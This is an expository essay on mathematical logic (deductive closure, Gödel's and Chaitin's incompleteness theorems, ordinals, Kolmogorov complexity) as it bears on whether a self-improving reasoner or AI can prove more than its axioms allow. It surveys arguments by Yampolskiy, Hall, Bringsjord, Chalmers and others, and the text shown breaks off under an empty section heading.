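# Can self-improvement take a reasoner beyond what its axioms prove?

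## Axioms, proof and incompleteness

A deductive reasoner starts from assumptions, called axioms, and draws conclusions from them by fixed rules. One argument against open-ended self-improvement holds that such a reasoner, human or machine, can only derive what its axioms already imply, however fast or clever it becomes. The argument takes its terms from mathematical logic, mostly from work that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski, Alan Turing and Gerhard Gentzen did in the 1930s. Whether the argument succeeds depends a good deal on exactly what those terms mean.

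### Theories, proofs and theorems

A theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference. In a toy example, every sentence has the form "n is even", where n is a positive whole number. The two axioms are "6 is even" and "10 is even". The one rule lets us infer "m + n is even" from "m is even" and "n is even", where m and n may be the same number.

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Suppose the only axioms are "6 is even" and "10 is even", and the only rule is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Then this is a proof: 6 is even (axiom); 12 is even (rule, 6 + 6); 10 is even (axiom); 22 is even (rule, 12 + 10). A theorem is a sentence that has a proof, so "22 is even" is a theorem. "14 is even" is true but is not a theorem, because the rule only produces sums of 6s and 10s, none of which equals 14. A fast reasoner will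 prove "1,000,000 is even" sooner than a slow one, but neither can prove "14 is even" from these axioms.

Checking a proof in a formal system takes no insight, because a mechanical procedure can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes this in the definition of a formal system, which requires a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. There can be infinitely many axioms, as long as the procedure can decide whether any given sentence is one of them.

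Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, has infinitely many axioms. A handful govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest come from the induction scheme, under which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. The scheme supplies one axiom for each property that a formula of the language can express. PA is a "first-order" theory, which means that its "for all" ranges over numbers and never over sets of numbers. Without induction, the basic axioms form a much weaker theory, Robinson arithmetic (Q), which is used mainly to show how little arithmetic Gödel's results need.

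ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is far stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA). Its objects are sets, and mathematicians encode numbers, functions and other mathematical objects as sets. It is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Without its axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite set exists, it has the same proof-theoretic strength as PA.

### Deductive closure

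The deductive closure of a set of axioms is the set of everything that follows from them by the rules, whether or not anyone has ever written out the proofs. Tarski studied this operation in the abstract in the 1920s and 1930s. With Cn(X) for the closure of X, and ⊆ for "is contained in", the properties that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Consequence Relations and Algebraic Logic* uses to define a consequence operation are these:

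- X ⊆ Cn(X). The closure contains the axioms.
- If X ⊆ Y, then Cn(X) ⊆ Cn(Y). The closure grows, or at any rate never shrinks, when someone adds axioms.
- Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X). Closing again adds nothing.

Adding "2 is even" to the toy theory as a third axiom enlarges the closure to include every positive even number, including 14. Adding "22 is even" instead leaves the closure unchanged, because 22 was already in it. Any proof that starts from "22 is even" can be turned into a longer proof from the original two axioms by inserting the four-line proof given earlier. The same substitution works for any theorem of any theory, so taking the closure again adds nothing.

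It is also why the slogan that a conclusion cannot exceed its axioms sounds obvious. A reasoner that proves a thousand theorems and adopts them all as new axioms can then reach distant conclusions by shorter routes. But since Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X), every one of those conclusions was already in the closure of its original axioms, and repeating the process adds nothing. This is correct as logic, but it assumes that the rules stay fixed and that every new axiom comes from inside the closure. An axiom from outside is a different case, as "2 is even" showed.

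### Listing, consistency and soundness

A set is computably enumerable if some program, which may run forever, lists its members. The theorems of any formal theory form such a set. A program can list them by going through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, checking whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of each proof it finds, so it eventually prints every theorem.

A decidable set meets a stricter requirement, that some program answers yes or no, in finite time, for every candidate. The toy theory is decidable, since "n is even" is a theorem exactly when n is an even number other than 2, 4, 8 or 14. PA is not decidable, assuming that it is consistent. Someone watching the list of PA's theorems for a particular sentence cannot in general tell whether it will appear later or never. No program can list PA's non-theorems, because running it alongside the program that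 lists the theorems would settle every case.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic a single contradiction yields a proof of every sentence, so an inconsistent theory is useless as a guide to what is true. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. A sound theory must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. For example, adding "7 is even" to the toy theory cannot create a contradiction, because the language has no word for "not", but it produces false theorems such as "17 is even". It also produces a true theorem that the theory lacked before, "14 is even", by way of 7 + 7. New axioms can therefore bring both new truths and new errors, and a check for contradictions will not tell them apart.

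### Gödel's two incompleteness theorems

A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is complete, and Tarski showed that the first-order theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry are too. In 1928 David Hilbert, then the leading figure in the foundations of mathematics, assumed that PA was also complete.

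Gödel proved the first incompleteness theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), and J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936. With his improvement, the theorem is that for any consistent theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q) and whose axioms some program can recognise, there is a sentence in the language of T that T neither proves nor refutes.

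Each of the conditions is necessary. An inconsistent theory proves everything and so is trivially complete. Presburger arithmetic can be complete because it does not contain Q. Taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom gives a theory that is sound and complete but useless, because no program can recognise its axioms.

The proof begins by giving every formula and every proof a code number. "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" then becomes a relation between two numbers, one that a calculation can settle, and T proves every correct instance of it and refutes every incorrect one. Let Prov(y) abbreviate "some x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y". A general construction, the diagonal lemma, mechanically produces a sentence G for which T proves

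G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the code of G. So G is true if and only if T does not prove it. Suppose T did prove G. That proof would have a code, T would prove Prov(⌜G⌝) by calculation, and from the equivalence it would follow that T also proves ¬G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and this makes G true. Suppose instead that T proved ¬G. Then T would prove that some number codes a proof of G while refuting that claim for each particular number in turn. No sound theory behaves like that. Gödel excluded the case with an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, and Rosser got rid of the assumption by using a craftier sentence.

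Computability gives a shorter proof that T is incomplete. If T were complete, a program could decide which sentences are theorems by listing the theorems until either the sentence or its negation appeared. But no program can do this for a consistent theory that contains Q, so T cannot be complete. *Gödel's Theorem*, an online notebook page, quotes the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's explanation that no Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) can list all the truths of arithmetic.

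The theorem concerns provability in one given theory, though people often take it to say that some truths cannot be proved at all. Adding G to T as a new axiom gives a larger theory that proves G in a single line. That theory has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further extension whose axioms a program can recognise, so adding one well-chosen axiom does not make T complete, although it did for the toy theory. Gödel pointed out that reasoning about his system from outside settles the sentence that the system leaves open. He added in a footnote that a stronger system, with objects of a higher type than any in the original, settles it formally. Not all the sentences that a theory leaves open are artificial. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every member of a certain family of number sequences eventually reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove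 this result.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns Con(T), the arithmetical sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which expresses that T is consistent. If T is consistent, has recognisable axioms and contains a little more arithmetic than Q (PA is more than enough), then T does not prove Con(T). The argument just given, from the consistency of T to the unprovability of G, is about code numbers and can be carried out within T, so T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

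The theorem requires the consistency sentence to use the ordinary notion of provability, because T does prove the "consistency" sentence based on Rosser's altered notion. A reflection principle, which asserts that whatever T proves is true, implies Con(T), so T cannot prove it in full either. By Löb's theorem, T proves only the trivial instances, those for sentences it already proves.

None of this casts doubt on PA. ZFC proves Con(PA), and most mathematicians would accept PA's consistency on weaker grounds. But since PA does not prove Con(PA), by the second theorem, adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA gives a theory that is consistent and still proves something false. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA, when no number does. A reasoner that adopted the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom and checked only for contradictions would never discover the error.

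### Ordinals

Con(PA) is provable in ZFC but not in PA, so theories differ in strength. Logicians often measure the difference with ordinals. An ordinal is a position in a well-ordered sequence that may continue past all finite numbers. "Well-ordered" means that every non-empty set of members has a first member, so a descent through the sequence must end.

The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ω is the first position after all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) gives the example of rearranging the natural numbers as 1, 2, 3, …, 0, with 0 after all the rest. In this order 0 has infinitely many predecessors but no immediate one, so it stands at position ω. The row 1, 2, 3, … has length ω, and adding 0 at the end makes the length ω + 1. Adding 0 at the front leaves the length at ω, so the length depends on which end the new element is added to.

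From there the ordinals continue through ω + 2 and ω + 3 to ω + ω, then to ω · ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and taller towers of exponents. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀, which is also the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Even ε₀ is the length of an ordering of the natural numbers. Every ordinal less than ε₀ has a finite name built from 0, addition and powers of ω, and a program can compute which of two names stands for the larger ordinal. Finite names like these are called ordinal notations.

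Gentzen connected ordinals with proof in 1936, when he proved the consistency of PA using very elementary arithmetic together with induction up to ε₀, which extends ordinary induction to the ordinals below ε₀. He assigned an ordinal less than ε₀ to each supposed proof of a contradiction in PA, and gave a mechanical operation that turns any such proof into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the operation would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so PA has no proof of a contradiction. PA proves the corresponding induction principle for each ordinal below ε₀, but not for ε₀ itself, since it would then prove Con(PA). In this sense ε₀ measures the proof-theoretic strength of PA. Rathjen, in *The art of ordinal analysis*, treats the classification of theories by such ordinals as the central theme of the subject.

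### Self-improvement and the question

A system improves itself, in the broad sense used here, when it changes its own methods, axioms or hardware, or when it builds a successor to carry on its work. Examples include a mathematician learning a new technique and a program rewriting its own search routine. A faster processor or a better order of search lets the system prove theorems sooner, but it does not change the axioms or rules, so the deductive closure stays the same. A new axiom may enlarge the closure. The three properties of closure do not settle whether the system could have found that axiom on its own, or what would justify its belief in it.

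A self-improving system's initial theory is the set of axioms and rules it starts with. If that theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem some truths cannot be proved from it. Can the system change itself so that it proves any of these truths and has good reason to trust the proof?

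## The argument that no improvement can add conclusions

One answer is that it cannot, because anything a system does to itself, it does by reasoning from the axioms it already has. This argument has no standard statement, and people usually offer it as a slogan. Written out, with T for the initial theory, it goes roughly like this:

1. The reasoner starts as a theory T.
2. Every change it makes to itself is a result of reasoning from T.
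3. Whatever results from reasoning from T is in the closure of T, and closing again adds nothing: Cn(Cn(T)) = Cn(T).
4. So after any number of changes, the reasoner can prove exactly what it could prove at the start.

The fact about closure is not in doubt. The weak point is the claim that every change is a result of reasoning. "Result" can mean a theorem the reasoner has derived or just an effect of running the program, and a change to the program's code may be a result only in the second sense. The argument works only if every change is a theorem, since the closure of T contains nothing else.

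### A program that outgrows its first theory

The toy theory starts with 6 and 10 and can only add. Suppose a program lists its theorems, and its code also instructs it to add a rule on the second day that m − n is even whenever m and n are even and m is greater than n. On the first day the program prints theorems such as "12 is even" and "16 is even", but it would never print "14 is even" however long the day lasted. On the second day it infers "4 is even" from 10 and 6, and then "14 is even" from 10 and 4. It can also get 2 from 6 and 4, and from 2 it can reach every positive even number.

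The program could not have derived the subtraction rule, because a rule about subtraction is not a sentence of the toy language. Instead, it carried out an instruction. Nothing came in from outside, yet the program ended up with theorems that its initial theory lacks, so the argument's conclusion is false.

The subtraction rule happens to be sound. An equally short instruction would have added the rule that n + 1 is even whenever n is, and the program would then have proved "7 is even". So a closed system can prove more than its initial theory does, but the example gives no reason to trust what such a system proves afterwards.

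Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a 2015 survey of obstacles to self-improvement, gives a proof by contradiction similar to the argument above. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem X, but then rewrites its own code and solves it. The rewriting could count as part of R's solution, so R was able to solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that no program can modify itself to solve a problem it could not already solve. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as that agent.

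The argument depends on what "cannot solve X" means. If it means that R will never solve X, by rewriting itself or in any other way, then the conclusion follows but only repeats the assumption. If it means that R cannot solve X with its current code, then the toy program is a counterexample, with "prove that 14 is even" as X. The remark that the rewriting could count as part of the solving switches from one meaning to the other. The second meaning is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether tomorrow's system will be better than today's.

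### The whole procedure as one machine

A defender of the argument can reply that the subtraction rule was in the code from the start, so the program's real axioms included it. This is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of "axioms" from the initial theory to the whole procedure, which is the initial theory plus the program that decides how the system will change itself. The whole procedure does have a limit, which we can prove in three steps.

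A closed system receives no information from outside after it starts. It has no sensors, no users and no random numbers from a physical source. Another program can simulate the system from its first moment and write down every sentence it asserts. If the system rewrites its own code, the simulation tracks the changes, because the code is data in the machine's memory. The simulation also includes any successors the system builds. So the set A of all sentences the system ever asserts is computably enumerable.

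Gödel's theorem requires axioms that a program can recognise, and being able to list A is not enough for that. Craig's theorem, which the logician William Craig published in 1953, gets around the difficulty with a trick. Let the list be a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Keep a₁ as it is, replace a₂ with "a₂ and a₂", replace a₃ with "a₃ and a₃ and a₃", and continue in the same way. Each new sentence is logically equivalent to the old one, so the closure stays the same. But a program can now recognise the axioms. Given a sentence, it counts the repetitions, runs the list as far as the entry with that number, and compares. If the sentence could be read as a repetition in more than one way, the program checks each reading. (If the list is finite, the trick is unnecessary, since a program can simply store all of A.)

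Let D be the deductive closure of A. If D is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic (Q), then by Gödel's first theorem there is a sentence that D neither proves nor refutes. Either that sentence or its negation is true, so some truth of arithmetic lies outside D, and the closed system never asserts it, however it modifies itself.

One of the missing truths is the Gödel sentence of D. Anyone who has the system's code can construct this sentence mechanically, and so can the system itself, since a program can contain a description of its own code. But the system cannot assert the sentence and stay sound, because D would then prove the sentence, which would make it false.

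The theorem does not apply to a program that prints every sentence of arithmetic. Such a program asserts every truth, but it also asserts every falsehood, so its closure is inconsistent. The toy program eventually asserts every truth that its language can express. The theorem does not apply to it either, because its language is far too limited to contain Q. Systems that retract some of their assertions need a separate analysis, because the sentences that such a system never retracts may not form a computably enumerable set.

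So the slogan that a reasoner cannot exceed its axioms has two readings:

- If "its axioms" means the initial theory, the slogan is false. The toy program exceeds its initial theory on the second day, and so does a program that starts with PA and later adds Con(PA).
- If "its axioms" means the whole procedure, the slogan is true of any closed system. If the system is also sound and has enough arithmetic, there are truths that it will never assert.

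The slogan has a true reading, but that reading is obvious and has little content, and the reading that sounds discouraging is false. The theorem does not imply that the ceiling is low. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is so weak that it does not prove x + y = y + x for all numbers x and y. A program could start with Q on the first day, switch to ZFC on the second, and from then on prove the theorems of ordinary mathematics. The theorem permits this, and it would be a vast improvement. One could object that the programmer did the improving by putting ZFC into the code. That is a fair complaint about the example, but it concerns where the new axioms came from and why anyone should believe them. The claim that the system can prove only what it could prove on the first day is still false.

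### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Many doubts about self-improving machines have come from experience rather than logic. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a view with a strong following in AI and cognitive science that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a "bootstrap fallacy". The main evidence was half a century of disappointment. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and programs with more general abilities had got them from programmers. Critics most often cited two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat: AM, which proposed mathematical concepts and conjectures, and Eurisko, which also revised its own search methods. Both seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress.

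Hall sets out two more arguments for the same side. The first is that chimpanzees learn but will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it, and that humans show no runaway self-improvement either. The second is that any learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. A stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what the learner can learn, so any usable learner must have limited generality.

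None of this proves impossibility, and Hall does not claim that it does. He accepts that the dictum is true of many particular machines and asks whether it holds for all possible ones. One of his reasons for doubt is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that finds any regularity in a string of symbols. No program can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and he infers that no theorem could stop every learning machine at the same fixed level. This is compatible with the whole-procedure theorem, under which every sound closed system with enough arithmetic has its own limit, but no limit is common to all of them. For any truth of arithmetic, some sound system can prove it, if only because that truth is one of its axioms.

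Hall finds the example of the scientific community the most compelling argument. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may become too set in his ways to see past the current paradigm. The community outlives its members and replaces one paradigm with another, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can eventually learn. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community, so unlimited self-improvement is possible after all. He adds that such improvement would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower than some writers had feared.

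Nobody has yet seen a bound, but that is weak evidence that there is none. More importantly, science is not a closed system, because telescopes and laboratories keep supplying it with information that no scientist could have deduced. Hall's example therefore does not contradict the whole-procedure theorem. It does count against the idea that reasoners must keep the assumptions they began with. Hall points out that people are born with an understanding of up, down and solid ground, and had to give it up to accept the picture in physics of planets spinning through space.

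### Machines of a higher class

In an interview for Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues that it is mathematically impossible for machines to match human intelligence and then build successively smarter machines. He says that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level", because theorems about the limits of machines would be meaningless if machines could build others that exceeded those limits. In his view, machines could only gain speed, which is different from intelligence, since Aristotle would be no less intelligent for having worked slowly.

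The levels here are classes of computing machine, ranked by the problems they can solve in principle. Ordinary computers, given unlimited time and memory, are Turing machines. A super-Turing machine, which nobody has built, would solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as deciding for every program whether it will halt.

The core of the claim is correct for Turing machines, by the same simulation that the whole-procedure theorem uses. If a Turing machine writes a program and then runs it, a single Turing machine has done both jobs, so a chain of programs that write programs never solves the halting problem. But the claim is too strong as a general statement about levels, because what a machine can create depends partly on what is available to run its output. For example, a device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can print a program that lists the theorems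 of PA, which an ordinary computer could run even though the device could not.

The larger problem is that "nothing but speed" does not follow from "no higher class". A program that lists the theorems of PA and one that lists the theorems of ZFC are both Turing machines, but only the ZFC program ever prints Con(PA), however fast the PA program runs. A system that moved from PA to ZFC would therefore gain many conclusions while staying in the same computational class.

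In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers answers a version of the argument that Bringsjord published in 2012 as *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*. In that version, AI can never match humans because it can never go beyond the Turing level, and humans are already beyond it. Chalmers replies that intelligence, as people ordinarily understand it, does not depend on computational class. If humans are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the range of intelligence possible at that level. Chalmers also finds little reason to place humans above the Turing level. If they are above it, some natural process must put them there, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same process in a machine.

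His remaining reply is that the theorem limits only what a machine can create from its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate, a machine able to observe and manipulate them might build a super-Turing machine from them. No one knows whether such processes exist, so this reply shows only that computability theory alone cannot rule out the possibility. The comparison of PA with ZFC is the safer answer to Bringsjord because it does not depend on exotic physics.

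### Reaching a program and choosing it

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a recent preprint by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), may overstate what self-improving machines can do, where Bringsjord may understate it. It offers a theorem on which a program of a certain kind can turn itself into any program. The paper starts from a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines seemed able to build only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. Von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical size can build only simpler things, while machines above it can build things as complex as themselves or more so. His self-reproducing machine had a constructor that could build anything from a blueprint, a device that copied blueprints, a controller, and a blueprint of all three.

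Zhang and colleagues transfer the idea from machines that build copies of themselves to programs that simulate themselves. They rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory by which a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. This partly answers Yampolskiy, who argues in his survey that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result, and that it would face an endless regress of models of models. A program avoids the regress by storing a description from which it can reconstruct its whole code, and by simulating itself for only a limited number of steps. Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is harder to remove, because having the code may not show a system how to improve it. The obstacle is the possibility that a system's complexity grows faster than its ability to understand itself, so that it can no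 more understand itself than a squirrel can understand how a squirrel's brain works.

In each cycle, the program in the preprint reads its own source code and simulates itself for a limited number of steps. An evaluator then assesses the record of the simulation, and a modifier uses that assessment to write the next version's code. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep modifying itself recursively without human help, and they call the point at which a system acquires it the introspection threshold. They think the available evidence does not show that any current language model has crossed it. They cite Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers but stops improving after a few rounds. They also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code but depends on outside benchmarks to identify which changes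 helped. These findings fit the conjecture but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, do not test it, and other explanations would also fit.

The theorem about reaching every program is a separate matter. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, storing each in a spare part of the program. Eventually the stored string is the code of the target program. A new modifier, which does nothing else, then outputs the target.

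The proof does not fit the definitions given with it. Under those definitions, each version produces its successor by running the evaluator and modifier it already contains, so it has exactly one possible successor. A program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged will never change. No program can reach every target, because its path ends as soon as it arrives at code without the self-improving structure. There are many such codes, and it can reach at most one of them. The proof does establish that someone free to replace the evaluator and modifier along the way could steer the program to any target. This result is useful for understanding how much of the code can be rewritten, but it does not show where the program will go on its own.

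Even if the theorem held as stated, a reasoner could reach a program without having grounds to select it. A procedure that enumerates all strings will reach a program that adds Con(PA) to PA, but also one that adds the negation of Con(PA), which is false. The enumeration gives no reason to prefer either program. In the proof, whoever writes the final modifier chooses the target.

Any grounds for selection would have to come from the evaluator, and the proof deliberately uses one that accepts everything. Zhang and colleagues note that a stricter evaluator selects among the reachable programs, but they prove that no evaluator can decide correctly, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute for all programs. An evaluator can still be right in particular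 cases, for instance when it has a proof that a specific successor is better. They also describe a variant of their program that changes itself only when it has such a proof, so the grounds for each change come from axioms supplied at the start.

None of this lets a closed system exceed the limit on its whole procedure. If the system asserts everything that each program it passes through asserts, it will assert both Con(PA) and its negation, and its closure will be inconsistent. If it asserts only what its evaluator approves, then the evaluator is part of the whole procedure. As long as the approved sentences have a sound closure that includes enough arithmetic, there are truths the evaluator will never approve.

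## The claim that a theorem cannot weigh more than its axioms

The argument also has a quantitative form. In this version, the information in a set of axioms or a program is measured in bits, and nothing a reasoner derives can contain more bits than the reasoner started with. This limit would apply to the whole procedure as well as to the initial theory, so if the argument were right, a closed system could not escape the limit by rewriting itself. The argument is based on a real theorem, but the theorem is much too narrow to support it.

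### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string w of 0s and 1s, written K(w), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints w and halts. Sentences, theories and programs also have a complexity, because strings can encode them. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits three people with arriving at the idea independently in the 1960s: Ray Solomonoff through induction, Andrei Kolmogorov through information, and Gregory Chaitin through randomness.

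A string of a million 0s and the first million binary digits of π both have very low complexity, because short programs can print them. For the results of a million coin tosses, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. This follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of each length has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

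K(w) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is added to it, so changing languages raises or lowers K(w) by at most the length of an interpreter. This length may be large, but it is the same for all strings.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

One can easily prove that a string has low complexity by running a short program that outputs it. Proving that a string has high complexity requires ruling out every short program, including those that run forever without giving any sign that they will. Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that every theory has some level of complexity that it cannot prove any string exceeds.

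Let T be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q) and whose axioms some program can recognise. Then there is a number L such that T proves no sentence of the form

K(w) > L,

for any string w, although the sentence is true for all but finitely many strings.

The proof uses a program that searches the proofs of T, shortest first, for one that proves "K(w) > L" for some w. When it finds such a proof, it prints that w and halts. Suppose L is 10,000 and the program has these parts (the sizes are invented, but the proof works the same way with real ones):

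- 8,000 bits for a proof checker, including the axioms and rules of T
- 1,900 bits for the instructions to search, recognise a sentence of the right form and print w
- 30 bits for the number 10,000, which has 14 binary digits. The program writes each digit twice and adds a two-bit marker to show where the number ends.

The whole program is 9,930 bits long. Suppose T proves "K(w) > 10,000" for some string w. The search will eventually find such a proof, print its w and halt. A program of 9,930 bits has then printed w, so K(w) is at most 9,930 and T has proved something false. This is impossible if T is sound. It is also impossible if T is merely consistent, because running the program is a finite calculation that T can reproduce, so T would also prove that K(w) is at most 10,000 and contradict itself. The search therefore never ends, and T proves no such sentence.

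The same reasoning works for any theory. The checker and the instructions have a fixed length, and the length needed to write L grows only with its number of digits, so a large enough L exceeds the length of the program that contains it.

Truths that T does not prove are easy to find. If we toss a coin 10,020 times and call the resulting string w, the chance that any program of 10,000 bits or fewer prints w is less than one in 500,000. So "K(w) > 10,000" is almost certainly true, but T does not prove it.

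The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which Bédard states with syllables. "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" is itself a description in nineteen syllables. Chaitin's proof replaces "described" with "printed by a program" and "cannot be" with "provably cannot be in T". The contradiction then disappears because the program's search never succeeds.

### Ten pounds of axioms

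Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, drew a much broader moral. He wanted to be able to say that with "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem", nobody could derive the theorem from the axioms. The idea goes back at least to 1974, according to the logician Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, who calls it Chaitin's heuristic principle and writes it as follows. If W assigns a weight to every theory and every sentence, then W obeys the principle when

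W(ψ) > W(T) implies that T does not prove ψ.

Kolmogorov complexity does not obey this principle, which would have supported the argument against self-improvement. The counterexamples are simple. Let w be the result of a million coin tosses. PA proves "w = w" (with w written out as a number) in a line or two. The sentence has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints "w = w" can be changed to print w by adding a short instruction to delete the second half. A proof checker for PA needs perhaps 10,000 bits, so on these figures the theorem is about a hundred times as complex as the axioms.

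All but finitely many of PA's theorems weigh more than PA itself. PA has infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many sentences are no heavier than PA, because there are only finitely many short programs. Salehi credits this observation to Don Fallis, who published it in 1996.

A small theory can contain such heavy theorems because listing everything can take fewer bits than picking out one item. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this with physics in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program that simulated the entire universe might need only about 500 bits, if the laws of nature are that short. A program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where the Earth is, so the Earth would have a far higher complexity than the whole universe. Similarly, a short program lists all the theorems of PA, and the million bits in "w = w" are needed to specify which theorem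 we mean.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the mistake to confusing the use of an expression with its mention. Boston has some 800,000 inhabitants, while the word "Boston" has six letters. Likewise, the complexity of a sentence is different from the complexity that the sentence attributes to something. Chaitin's theorem limits only how much complexity a theory can prove an object has. If w is the million coin tosses, the sentences "K(w) > 10,000" and "K(w) < 1,100,000" are about equally complex, because both contain w. PA proves the upper bound by running a program that contains w and prints it, but it does not prove the lower bound, at least if a search program for PA fits within 10,000 bits. The complexity of the sentences therefore cannot explain why PA proves one and not the other.

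### Attempts to repair the scales

Chaitin accepted the point and amended the principle in 1992 to say that a theorem may be more complex than the axioms, but one cannot prove such a theorem and also know that it is more complex. He then offered a version he called "totally unobjectionable", in which axioms of complexity N cannot yield a theorem asserting that a specific object has a complexity substantially greater than N. This is correct, but Salehi points out that it only restates the incompleteness theorem. The amended principle follows from that theorem, but it is much weaker than the claim that theorems more complex than the axioms cannot be derived.

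Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), tried to save the original principle by changing the measure. They subtract the length of a sentence from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − length of x.

Calude and Jürgensen use δ, a sentence's complexity K minus its length. (Their K uses programs that mark their own end, which makes no difference to the argument here.) Subtracting the length deals with trivial theorems such as "n + 1 = 1 + n", which become more complex as n grows but also become longer, so δ stays bounded. They prove that for any sound theory with enough arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has δ greater than N, and conclude that the heuristic principle is correct for δ.

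Salehi objects with a counterexample. Take any sentence S whose δ is well above N, and form the sentence "if 0 = 1, then S". The new sentence is only a few symbols longer than S, and its complexity is at most slightly lower, because a short instruction recovers S from it. Its δ is therefore also above N. But the theory proves "if 0 = 1, then S" whatever S is, because it refutes 0 = 1, so it has a theorem above the supposed limit.

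No such S exists, because a program can print any grammatical sentence by quoting it, and the program's length is roughly that of the sentence plus a constant. The bound on theorems therefore survives. Grenet (2018), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrects a mistake in the definition of δ and notes that the upper bound in the proof covers all well-formed formulas. But if the bound holds for every sentence, including false ones such as "0 = 1", it does not explain why any sentence is unprovable.

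Any measure that weighs sentences by how they are written has a more basic problem. Two sentences that prove each other must have the same weight, since otherwise the lighter would prove the heavier. So "0 = 0" must weigh the same as an equally trivial statement of a million symbols, and the same as "w = w" for every w. Neither K nor δ assigns them all the same weight.

Salehi asks which weighings can obey the principle. Giving everything the same weight works, but tells us nothing. To rule out such cases he adds a requirement that theories may have equal weights only if each proves everything the other does. No weighing in whole numbers can then obey the principle, because between Q and a stronger theory there is an endless ascending series of further theories, and only finitely many whole numbers fit between two given ones. Real numbers can do it. List all the sentences of the language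 as ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, and give the theory T the weight

V(T) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which T proves ψₙ.

The binary digits of a theory's weight, V(T), record, sentence by sentence, what T proves. A theory that proves more therefore has a greater weight, and no theory can prove one heavier than itself. But working out the weight requires already knowing the theorems.

Salehi proves that no program can compute the weight of every sentence of first-order logic under a weighing that meets both requirements. Suppose a program could. It could then test whether logic alone proves a sentence ψ by comparing the weight of ψ's negation with the weight of a contradiction. The two weights would be equal exactly when ψ is provable, so the program would decide which sentences are provable in first-order logic, which no program can do. A scale that obeys the principle exists, but it therefore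 cannot serve as an independent test of what a reasoner might derive.

### A bound that does not measure strength

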